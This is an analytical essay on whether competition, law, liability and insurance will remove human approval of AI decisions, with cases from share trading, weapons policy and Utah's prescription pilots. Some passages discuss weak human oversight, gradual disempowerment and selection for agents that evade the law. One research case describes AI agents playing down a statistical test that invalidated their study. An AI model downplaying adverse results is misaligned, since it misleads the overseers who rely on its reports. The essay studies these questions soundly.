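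The scoring also favours the human decisions. If the lead researcher refused to publish a flawed study, the run counted as a success because the system had contained the failure. This is a reasonable way to measure safety, since approval is meant to stop bad work. But some of the improvement comes from runs that produced no usable study, and Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long the researcher spent on each decision. A firm would need to know both how many runs ended this way and how long the decisions took to work out whether the checks were worth their cost.

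In one of their cases, the agents proposed to measure how a rural health-insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing people in the countryside with people in cities. A standard statistical test showed that the two groups had been diverging before the scheme began, which made the comparison invalid. In early drafts, the agents played this down and tried to repair the analysis. The human lead researcher, who had seen the test result, decided not to publish.

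Earlier research explains why human review can do so well here and so badly in the tester experiment. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Tasks that involved choosing between options tended to show losses, while creating content showed more gains.

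The experiments predate today's agents, but the pattern they found fits these cases. Anthropic's check was far better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands, so the testers added almost nothing. The lead researcher, by contrast, could probably judge a causal argument better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 could. As models improve, they will outperform human reviewers on more kinds of decision, and a human check that helped in 2026 may stop helping through no one's fault.

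### Designing checks that catch errors

The evidence favours a few checks by people who know the task, made while their answers can still change the outcome. It is stronger for some of these features than for others. Anthropic's figures on prompts suggest that frequent requests make reviewers less attentive, and the economics study shows that a few decisions can be enough. That study changed other things besides timing, so the effect of timing is harder to isolate. Expertise surely matters for judging a causal argument, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment were also professionals, and most of them still approved the dangerous command.

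A shop could apply this by giving a clerk ten large refunds to review each morning instead of 240 small ones spread over the day. The clerk would look at the order and the photograph and write down an answer before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order because people tend to move towards any answer they have already seen. They also advise that the reviewer shouldn't gain from approval, so the clerk's bonus shouldn't depend on clearing the queue. To maintain their skills, the clerk could handle some claims each week without the agent. Users may dislike these measures, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that don't slow them down.

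A firm can measure the detection rate of any review design by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers stop. Small samples can mislead. If reviewers catch 3 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, while catching 14 of 100 narrows the range to between 8% and 22%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, or the result won't show how well reviewers catch real errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to optimize for the measure. A clerk who knows that the firm counts only missed errors can score perfectly by refusing every refund, so the firm has to count wrongly refused refunds as well.

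## How to judge whether competition will remove human approval

A firm may drop reviewers who catch enough errors to pay for themselves because a faster rival is taking its customers. The break-even rule counts those lost customers as a cost of delay, but how many a firm loses depends on what its rivals do. If every tax preparer takes a week to file a return, the delay costs each firm almost nothing, but once one of them files in an hour, the others can lose much of their business.

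In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push companies across the economy to reduce human oversight. They argue that as AI gets better at choosing investments and managing supplies, companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind and may become uncompetitive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes strong pressure to reduce oversight despite the potential harm. Neither work estimates the size of this disadvantage, so a forecaster has to judge it field by field.

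### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, use AI to prepare tax returns, and each earns $10 million a year while a person approves every return. Dropping approval would save a firm $1 million in wages but cost it $3 million in correcting mistakes, a net loss of $2 million. But clients like speed, so if only one firm drops approval, it also takes $4 million of business from the other. The table shows annual profits in millions of dollars.

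| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A drops approval | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by dropping approval, and the same is true for B. So both drop it. Both are then equally fast, so neither gains clients, and each earns $8 million instead of $10 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

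Changing one payoff can reverse the result. The next table shows only A's profit, but B's position is the same.

| What changes | Both keep | Only B drops | Only A drops | Both drop | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 12 | 8 | Drop |
| A firm without approval must pay clients $3 million more for its errors | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Keep |
| Clients pay $3 million more to a firm that keeps approval | 13 | 9 | 12 | 8 | Keep |
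| Clients pay this extra only while both firms keep approval | 13 | 6 | 12 | 8 | Do the same as B |

A firm gains only $2 million by dropping approval, so it has reason to keep approval if dropping it would add more than $2 million in liability. The premium clients pay for approved returns would also have to exceed $2 million to have this effect, and clients would have to be able to tell which returns a person really checked. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers usually know little about how safe an AI system is. A firm could charge extra for approval while its staff click through hundreds of returns an hour without really checking them.

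In the last row, one firm's scandal makes clients distrust both, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If each expects the other to keep human approval, both will keep it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares such situations to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Firms may likewise drop human approval just because they keep hearing that it will disappear.

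The number of rivals also affects whether firms keep human approval. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending they all depend on. The same arithmetic applies to any loss that rivals share. Suppose dropping approval saves a firm $1 per decision but costs the industry $5 in lost trust, spread equally. With three firms, each bears $1.67 of the loss it causes, which is more than it saves, so it keeps approval, but with ten, each bears only 50 cents and drops approval. A tax of $4.50 per unapproved decision, equal to the loss that falls on the other nine, would make all ten keep it.

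Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements between firms would not hold, but firms in their model choose only once, while real firms compete year after year. If A breaks an agreement to keep approval, it gains $2 million in the first year. If B then drops approval too, A earns $2 million less in every later year than it would have under the agreement. A firm that plans more than two years ahead should therefore keep the agreement, provided its rival would notice a breach within a year. That condition is hard to meet because outsiders can rarely see whether anyone approves a decision.

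Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't race to cut safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, because a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A cautious firm might therefore keep its human reviewers for a year, watch what happens to its rivals and lose little.

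### The long-run arguments

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the idea of competition to AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three, because firms use different agents, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever works.

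Hendrycks adds a more controversial premise, that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may win more business. In that case, competition would remove human overseers and also spread the agents that most need oversight.

In his much more ordinary account of how approval ends, people check an AI's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and stop checking to save money. Even a firm without rivals might stop checking, for the reasons given in the break-even rule. Competition makes this happen sooner and pressures firms that would rather wait.

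Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, so evolution can meet them and still differ greatly from the blind selection that produced lions and viruses. People choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, and they can choose obedient ones. Engineers also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and make large, planned changes. Hendrycks had partly anticipated these objections by arguing that new versions need only resemble old ones, however the resemblance comes about. His argument addresses the point about borrowed ideas, but it doesn't establish which traits buyers will prefer.

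The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. In a later essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also accepts that selection works as well in computers as in living things. Their disagreement over selfishness matters less than it seems for forecasting whether human approval will last. Firms may let obedient AI work without approving each action, as a farmer does with a well-bred sheepdog.

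Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. In their account, if AI replaces that work, people lose some of their influence over both, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Losses in one area can also spread to others, as when companies use profits from AI to shape the law. Humanity could eventually lose control of its future permanently.

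Part of this argument is that once firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people in it. That would worsen the shortage of reviewers that Catalini and colleagues predict.

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will stay in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition would then concentrate power in a few people rather than disempower everyone. It also argues that the governments and companies leading in AI should be able to agree on limits that protect themselves, because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. *Gradual Disempowerment* is less optimistic about coordination, because the companies that gain from AI can use their wealth to weaken the institutions that would have to organise it.

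The objection concedes that competition can remove human approval, since it describes competing by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. An owner can keep the profits, and the power to replace the system, without approving anything it does. Formal approval can also outlast real control. British monarchs still give assent to every Act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708.

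Jedlička objects that these gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People who lose from automated decisions can organise, vote and protest. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door, while people decide whether to go through it. His objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend today's incentives. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds, and in share trading even a frightening failure didn't bring back human approval.

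### What happened in share trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, said in a press release that the market had moved from people shouting on exchange floors to computers, and that trading times had fallen from seconds to microseconds, or millionths of a second (SEC, 2010).

In high-speed trading, nobody can approve each order. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares at $10, and news then makes them worth $10.05. A computer can withdraw the offer in less than a thousandth of a second. If a person has to approve the withdrawal, which takes at least a second, faster traders will buy the shares at the old price and the firm will lose five cents on each. Even better reviewers would be too slow, so the firm has to drop approval or leave that kind of trading.

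In high-frequency trading, computers place orders within tiny fractions of a second. The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011) dates the rise of this trading to new SEC rules for electronic exchanges in 1998. It made up less than 10% of American share trades at the start of the 2000s and over 70% of exchange volume about a decade later. Other estimates were lower. The opening speaker at an SEC roundtable said estimates varied widely, with some at 50% or more.

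On these figures, the change from a small minority to a majority took roughly ten years. However, high-frequency trading has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes, and it isn't the same as trading without approval. Pension funds and other slower investors also use software that splits a large order into thousands of small trades that nobody approves individually, so the unapproved share was probably higher than the high-frequency share.

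An automated sell order set off the crash of 6 May 2010. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that an investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The investor could have had a trader manage the sale, but instead used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

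High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In about 15 seconds after 2:45, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading volume was high even though there were few real buyers. Because the selling program responded to volume, those trades alone would have led it to sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute.

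The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed the emphasis on one seller. It said the seller's order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% while the selling program was running (CME Group, 2010). The official inquiry also blamed the interaction between selling programs and trading algorithms, according to its lessons reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010).

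The investor was reducing the risk on a $75 billion portfolio, which didn't require reacting in microseconds. The trader also had slower options, so speed doesn't explain the seller's decision. Someone had approved the plan but not its individual steps. A person selling by hand would probably have noticed a 3% fall within a few minutes and at least paused. Firms can therefore drop approval for convenience in the same market where others drop it because they have to.

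Automatic limits provided the control that human approval no longer could. CME Group already capped the size of orders and rejected those priced too far from the market. Its software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds during the crash, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. Within weeks, the SEC approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. Later that year, it required brokers to check orders automatically against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, had supported the proposed rule because some poorly funded brokers were giving electronic traders market access without enough real-time checks.

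These rules also changed how firms compete. A trading firm that slows down on its own loses money to its rivals, but a pause across the whole exchange stops every firm at once.

A trading pause can cause problems if it covers only part of the market. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England found that pauses at CME may have amplified a sudden fall in the pound in October 2016.

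The two-firm game doesn't fit this history perfectly, because removing human approval may have left many investors better off. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that algorithmic trading improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, although some kinds may make periods of stress worse. There is less pressure to restore approval after a bad day if everyone gains on most days.

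### Speed in war

The case for speed is clearest in defence against missiles and rockets, where the operator of a system such as the C-RAM may have only half a second to react. Hendrycks expects competition between countries to lead them to give AI more decisions.

The war in Ukraine suggests that lost communications can be as important a reason as reaction time for taking people out of the loop. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that finishes an attack after the link fails. The operator is then out of the loop for the last part of the attack and can't call the drone back, but has usually already chosen the target, a decision that often allows more time.

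### Signs that a field is under pressure

Four signs suggest that competition will remove human approval: speed decides who wins, results are visible quickly, others bear the losses, and no rule binds all the rivals. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of decision.

| Decision | Speed decides who wins | Results are visible quickly | Losses fall on others | No common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
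| Share trades in the 2000s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Tax returns in the two-firm game | Yes | Speed yes, errors no | Partly | Yes |
| A shop's refunds | Rarely | Within days | Rarely | Yes |
| A doctor's prescriptions | Rarely | Often not | Yes | No |

To test the first sign, a forecaster can ask how much business a firm would lose by answering later. That depends on whether customers notice the delay. A rival gains nothing by dropping a review that adds two minutes to a three-day parcel delivery, but a two-minute delay may lose the sale if customers take the first acceptable offer.

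Quick results can encourage firms to remove human approval, because they let a firm prove that its system is reliable and let rivals copy it. They can also discourage removal by exposing mistakes while customers can still leave. Competition is most likely to remove approval when the gains appear at once and the harm takes years, because rivals will have copied the change before anyone sees the harm. For example, a tax preparer that stops having a person approve each return can advertise one-hour filing this spring, while the tax office may not find the errors until long afterwards.

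To assess the third sign, the forecaster needs to estimate how much of the damage the firm itself pays for. A shop that refunds the wrong customer loses its own money, but even without competitive pressure, it may drop human approval if reviews cost more than they save.

A rule can stop competition from removing human approval only if it requires that approval and covers every serious rival, including those abroad or on another exchange. The rules for share trading capped orders and paused markets but let firms keep trading without a person approving each order. Such limits can even speed up the loss of human approval elsewhere, because firms have less to fear from an unapproved mistake when the damage is capped.

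## How to check what law, liability and insurance allow

Many laws on automated decisions resemble the share-trading rules. They limit what a system may do, or make sure that someone can stop it, without requiring a person to approve each action. Officials and companies may call all of this "human oversight", so a forecaster has to read the rule itself. Four questions cover most fields:

1. Does the law require a human decision? A rule may require a person to approve each action, to be able to step in, or to approve the system once before anyone uses it. Only the first keeps a human in the loop.
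2. Who pays for an error? It may be the firm that uses the system, the company that built it or the person it harmed.
3. Will anyone insure the system, and does the insurer charge less if a person approves each decision?
4. Can the system get the accounts, passwords and licences that the work needs?

No law requires a clerk to approve a £40 refund, the shop bears the loss, the sum is too small to insure, and payment companies already let software send refunds. Whether a clerk stays in the loop therefore depends only on the break-even rule. For a prescription, any of these four factors could keep a doctor in the loop.

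### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European privacy regulators treat this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023.

The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

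Article 22 therefore requires a person to take a real part in each significant decision unless an exception applies. If one does, the system can act alone, and a lender's automatic refusal can stand until the applicant asks an employee to review it. A small refund is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and an order for more kettles isn't a decision about a person.

Courts have made it harder for companies to avoid the ban by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In the 2023 case, a German credit agency called SCHUFA had scored someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic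 role in shutting drivers out of their accounts. The court treated nominal approval much as Human Rights Watch treats nominal supervision of a weapon.

These rulings could lead firms to remove human approval as well as protect it. A firm whose clerks only click "approve" can give them enough time to decide, or it can remove them and rely on a contract or consent. Removing them will often be cheaper, although the firm must then handle appeals and explain its decisions. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their data.

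Lawmakers have also begun to loosen the rule. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms automate most decisions that significantly affect people, if they inform those people and offer human review. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed stating that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it.

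### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The article requires human approval of each decision only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

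Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point. The tester experiment suggests that an overseer with a stop button may still miss most errors. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so how strictly regulators will interpret the word "effectively" is unknown.

Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed it, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a European lender has to comply with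 Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

### The US weapons directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the American policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't require a human to approve each attack. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, but the directive doesn't require every weapon to let them stop an attack in progress. These requirements are weaker than a Pentagon official suggested in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, where the official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

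It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. This is close to the earlier test for plans, since the operator can name what the weapon will hit after picking a formation but not after picking a model.

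The directive does require approval of the weapon itself. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

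These exemptions may be wide. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. But the department may have proposed few weapons that needed it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that there is a different gap, because officials still apply the definition to drones and missiles, although the software that assigns targets to them may soon make the decision to strike. It argues that the directive should cover that software too.

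The policy is also changing. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but by late that month the government had published no new version to replace the 2023 text, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post article. Tan also reports that American and Russian diplomats cut a provision from a draft United Nations text that called for people to review targets identified by an AI system.

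A supplier's terms can be stricter than the law. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the June memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can switch off an AI system the military depends on. A supplier's restriction may therefore not survive pressure from a determined customer, especially one that can buy elsewhere.

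### Utah withdraws approval in stages

American states normally let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines. Utah kept that law but allows exceptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

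In January 2026, Utah made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. At that point the agreement didn't cover first-time prescriptions, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could renew that class alone, and then about 10% of later renewals, chosen at random. Physicians therefore stop checking every renewal sooner for commonly prescribed classes, while a rarely used class may never reach 250.

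In an April letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By October the state had gone further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, under supervision that loosens in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

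| Patients | What the physician does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Human in the loop |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Out of the loop, unless the review comes before the first dose |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Out of the loop |

If the pilot treats 5,000 patients, a physician will have approved prescriptions in advance for only 2% of them.

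The first stage provides limited evidence. By the rule of three used earlier, 100 prescriptions without an error show only that the true error rate is probably below 3%. After 500, the limit falls to 0.6%, assuming the physicians notice every error. This is tolerable because the AI can choose only among a few treatments that patients put on their skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin pills, for example, which can cause severe birth defects. A 3% error rate would be a nuisance with acne creams but could kill people if the AI were prescribing blood thinners.

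The list also limits what the pilot can prove. Success with acne would show that the software can follow rules in a simple case, but Utah would need new evidence before extending the permission to riskier drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce describes these agreements as temporary relief, not an endorsement of the technology.

### Who pays for an error

A firm usually can't avoid paying damages by blaming its software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the case to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

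The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the cost on developers. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker must compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data that a defect causes, even if it took every care. The injured person must normally prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker doesn't owe the victim any less if someone else, such as a doctor who approved the output, contributed to the harm.

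The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make claims over careless use of AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Those claims still depend mostly on national law.

More liability doesn't always lead firms to use more human approval. Suppose 1% of decisions each cause $1,000 of damage, a reviewer catches 10% of these errors, and an automatic check catches 90%. A firm that must pay for all the damage, however careful it was, saves an average of $9 per decision with the check and $1 with the reviewer. If they cost about the same, it will choose the check. Now suppose the firm pays only when it has been careless, and courts consider it careless to let AI act without human approval. The firm may then keep a reviewer who catches almost nothing, because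 the reviewer's approval protects it in court. If courts later decide that a careful firm would have used the automatic check, the same law will give firms a reason to use the check instead.

### Whether anyone will insure it

Some insurers have started to exclude claims related to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Because such exclusions can apply even when a person approved the AI's output, they discourage firms from using AI for risky work but give a firm that already uses it little reason to keep a human reviewer.

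Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average stays the same. But the insurer then pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about one year in 100, which a small insurer couldn't survive.

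Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Such policies could help firms remove human approval sooner, because insurers can combine results from many firms. As described earlier, a firm may need 30,000 correct decisions to show that an agent is reliable enough. If 100 similar firms use the same agent, an insurer can collect that many results after each firm has made only 300 decisions.

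An insurer can also charge more when no human approves the system's decisions. If a retailer's premium is $50,000 a year with human approval and $120,000 without it, dropping approval adds $70,000. If each review costs $1, a retailer that makes 100,000 decisions a year saves $30,000 overall by dropping reviews, while one that makes 50,000 loses $20,000. These figures leave out any losses the policy doesn't cover. The terms of real policies would be excellent evidence for a forecaster, but the market is young, and insurers have few past claims to help them set a fair price.

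### Accounts, payments and identity

An AI agent can't own a bank account or hold a medical licence, so it has to act through a person or company that can. Contract law is less of an obstacle, because nearly all US states have adopted a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did.

Payments are harder, at least for consumers in Europe. EU rules generally require a person who pays online to confirm the payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint, with exceptions that include small and recurring payments. An agent that finds a €300 flight may therefore have to wait for its user to confirm the payment, even if the user would let it buy the ticket alone. The rule was meant to prevent fraud, but it works as per-decision approval. It matters less for the shop's refunds, because companies can often use separate payment procedures.

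New payment systems replace that confirmation with limits set beforehand. Visa and Mastercard both announced ways for agents to pay by card in April 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, lets a user who is present sign for an exact basket of goods. A user who will be away can sign an instruction in advance with limits such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent then buys whatever fits. Only the second method takes the user out of the loop for each purchase. The signed instruction leaves a record of what the user allowed, which helps settle who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing. It is less clear whether European banks can accept such an instruction as proof that the user authorised a purchase they never saw.

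If an agent logs in with its user's password, the website can't tell the two apart, and the user can't cancel the agent's access without changing the password. Giving the agent its own credentials solves both problems and lets the user limit it to fewer permissions than they have. But it also lets websites turn agents away. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, alleging that the agent didn't identify itself. A website can refuse an agent even if its user lets it act without approval.

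### How quickly permission can change

Laws change slowly, which delays restrictions on AI systems as well as permission to use them. The EU's product liability rules replace a directive from 1985, and Article 14 of the AI Act will first apply more than six years after the Commission proposed it. Where no law requires human approval, as with most refunds and most programming, firms remain free to drop it until legislators act. People who expect a slow transition often point to institutions, and their argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where the law already reserves decisions for people.

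Even there, officials can move quickly by granting exceptions. Utah went from allowing renewals to allowing new prescriptions in about nine months, over the objections of most of its medical board. But an exception for one company establishes only first use. Utah has about 1% of the US population, its agreements are temporary, and other states have their own licensing laws. Majority use would probably require many states to change their rules, and insurers and pharmacies to accept the result.

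Permission can also end quickly after an accident. California suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Harm that is spread across many people can take much longer to stop. In 2016, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the Australian government stopped having staff check welfare debts that software had calculated by averaging people's yearly income. The number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Many of the debts were wrong, but the government kept relying on this method until late 2019. In 2020 it agreed to repay about 470,000 debts.

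One regulator could suspend Cruise's permit, and everyone could see what had gone wrong. The Australian claimants had to show, case by case, that the calculation was unlawful. A forecaster can allow for such reversals by estimating how likely they are each year. If a field has a 10% chance per year of an accident serious enough to suspend permission, the chance of at least one suspension within ten years is about 65%. If each suspension lasts two years, a forecast that assumes steady progress will probably be too early.

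## How to choose historical comparisons for the speed of spread

Once a field permits AI systems to make decisions without human approval, a forecaster still has to estimate how quickly such decisions will become the majority. Forecasters usually assume the speed at which an earlier technology spread, and the choice of technology can determine the forecast. American factories took about three decades to move from steam to electric motors. Anthropic previewed a mode in its coding agent that doesn't require approval for each action, and made it the default on several plans less than five months later.

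### The adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as the last users hold out. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year in which the share reaches 50%, e is about 2.718, and r sets the speed. The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the share that has switched divided by the share that has not. On a logistic curve the odds grow at the same rate every year, and r is that rate, compounded continuously. Going from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (odds of 9 to 1) takes an 81-fold rise. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so:

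years from 10% to 90% = 4.4 ÷ r

| Growth rate of the odds (r) | Odds multiply each year by | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 22 | 44 |

Forecasters can rarely tell from early data which row applies. Suppose a survey of 2,000 insurers finds that 2% settle most claims without approval, and a survey of the same size a year later finds 4%. The best estimate of r is 0.71, which means the share would take about six years to grow from 10% to 90%. Sampling error alone widens that to a range of about four to 13 years. With only 200 insurers in each survey, the forecaster could not rule out that the share had fallen.

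A larger survey would not show where the curve will level off. The table shows two curves that both start at 1% with r = 0.7, but one levels off at 100% and the other at 20%.

| Year | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 9% |
| 6 | 40% | 16% |
| 8 | 73% | 19% |
| 10 | 92% | 20% |

After two years, hardly any survey could show whether a practice will level off at a low share or a high one. Decisions made without human approval could level off at a low share, because organisations may drop approval for small, reversible decisions and keep it for the rest. If those small decisions make up only a fifth of a field's total, unapproved decisions would never become the majority, however fast they grew at first.

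### Factory electrification

The best-known example of slow spread comes from *Computer and Dynamo*, in which the economic historian Paul David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. His precedent was the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. In 1900, he wrote, people might have said that dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

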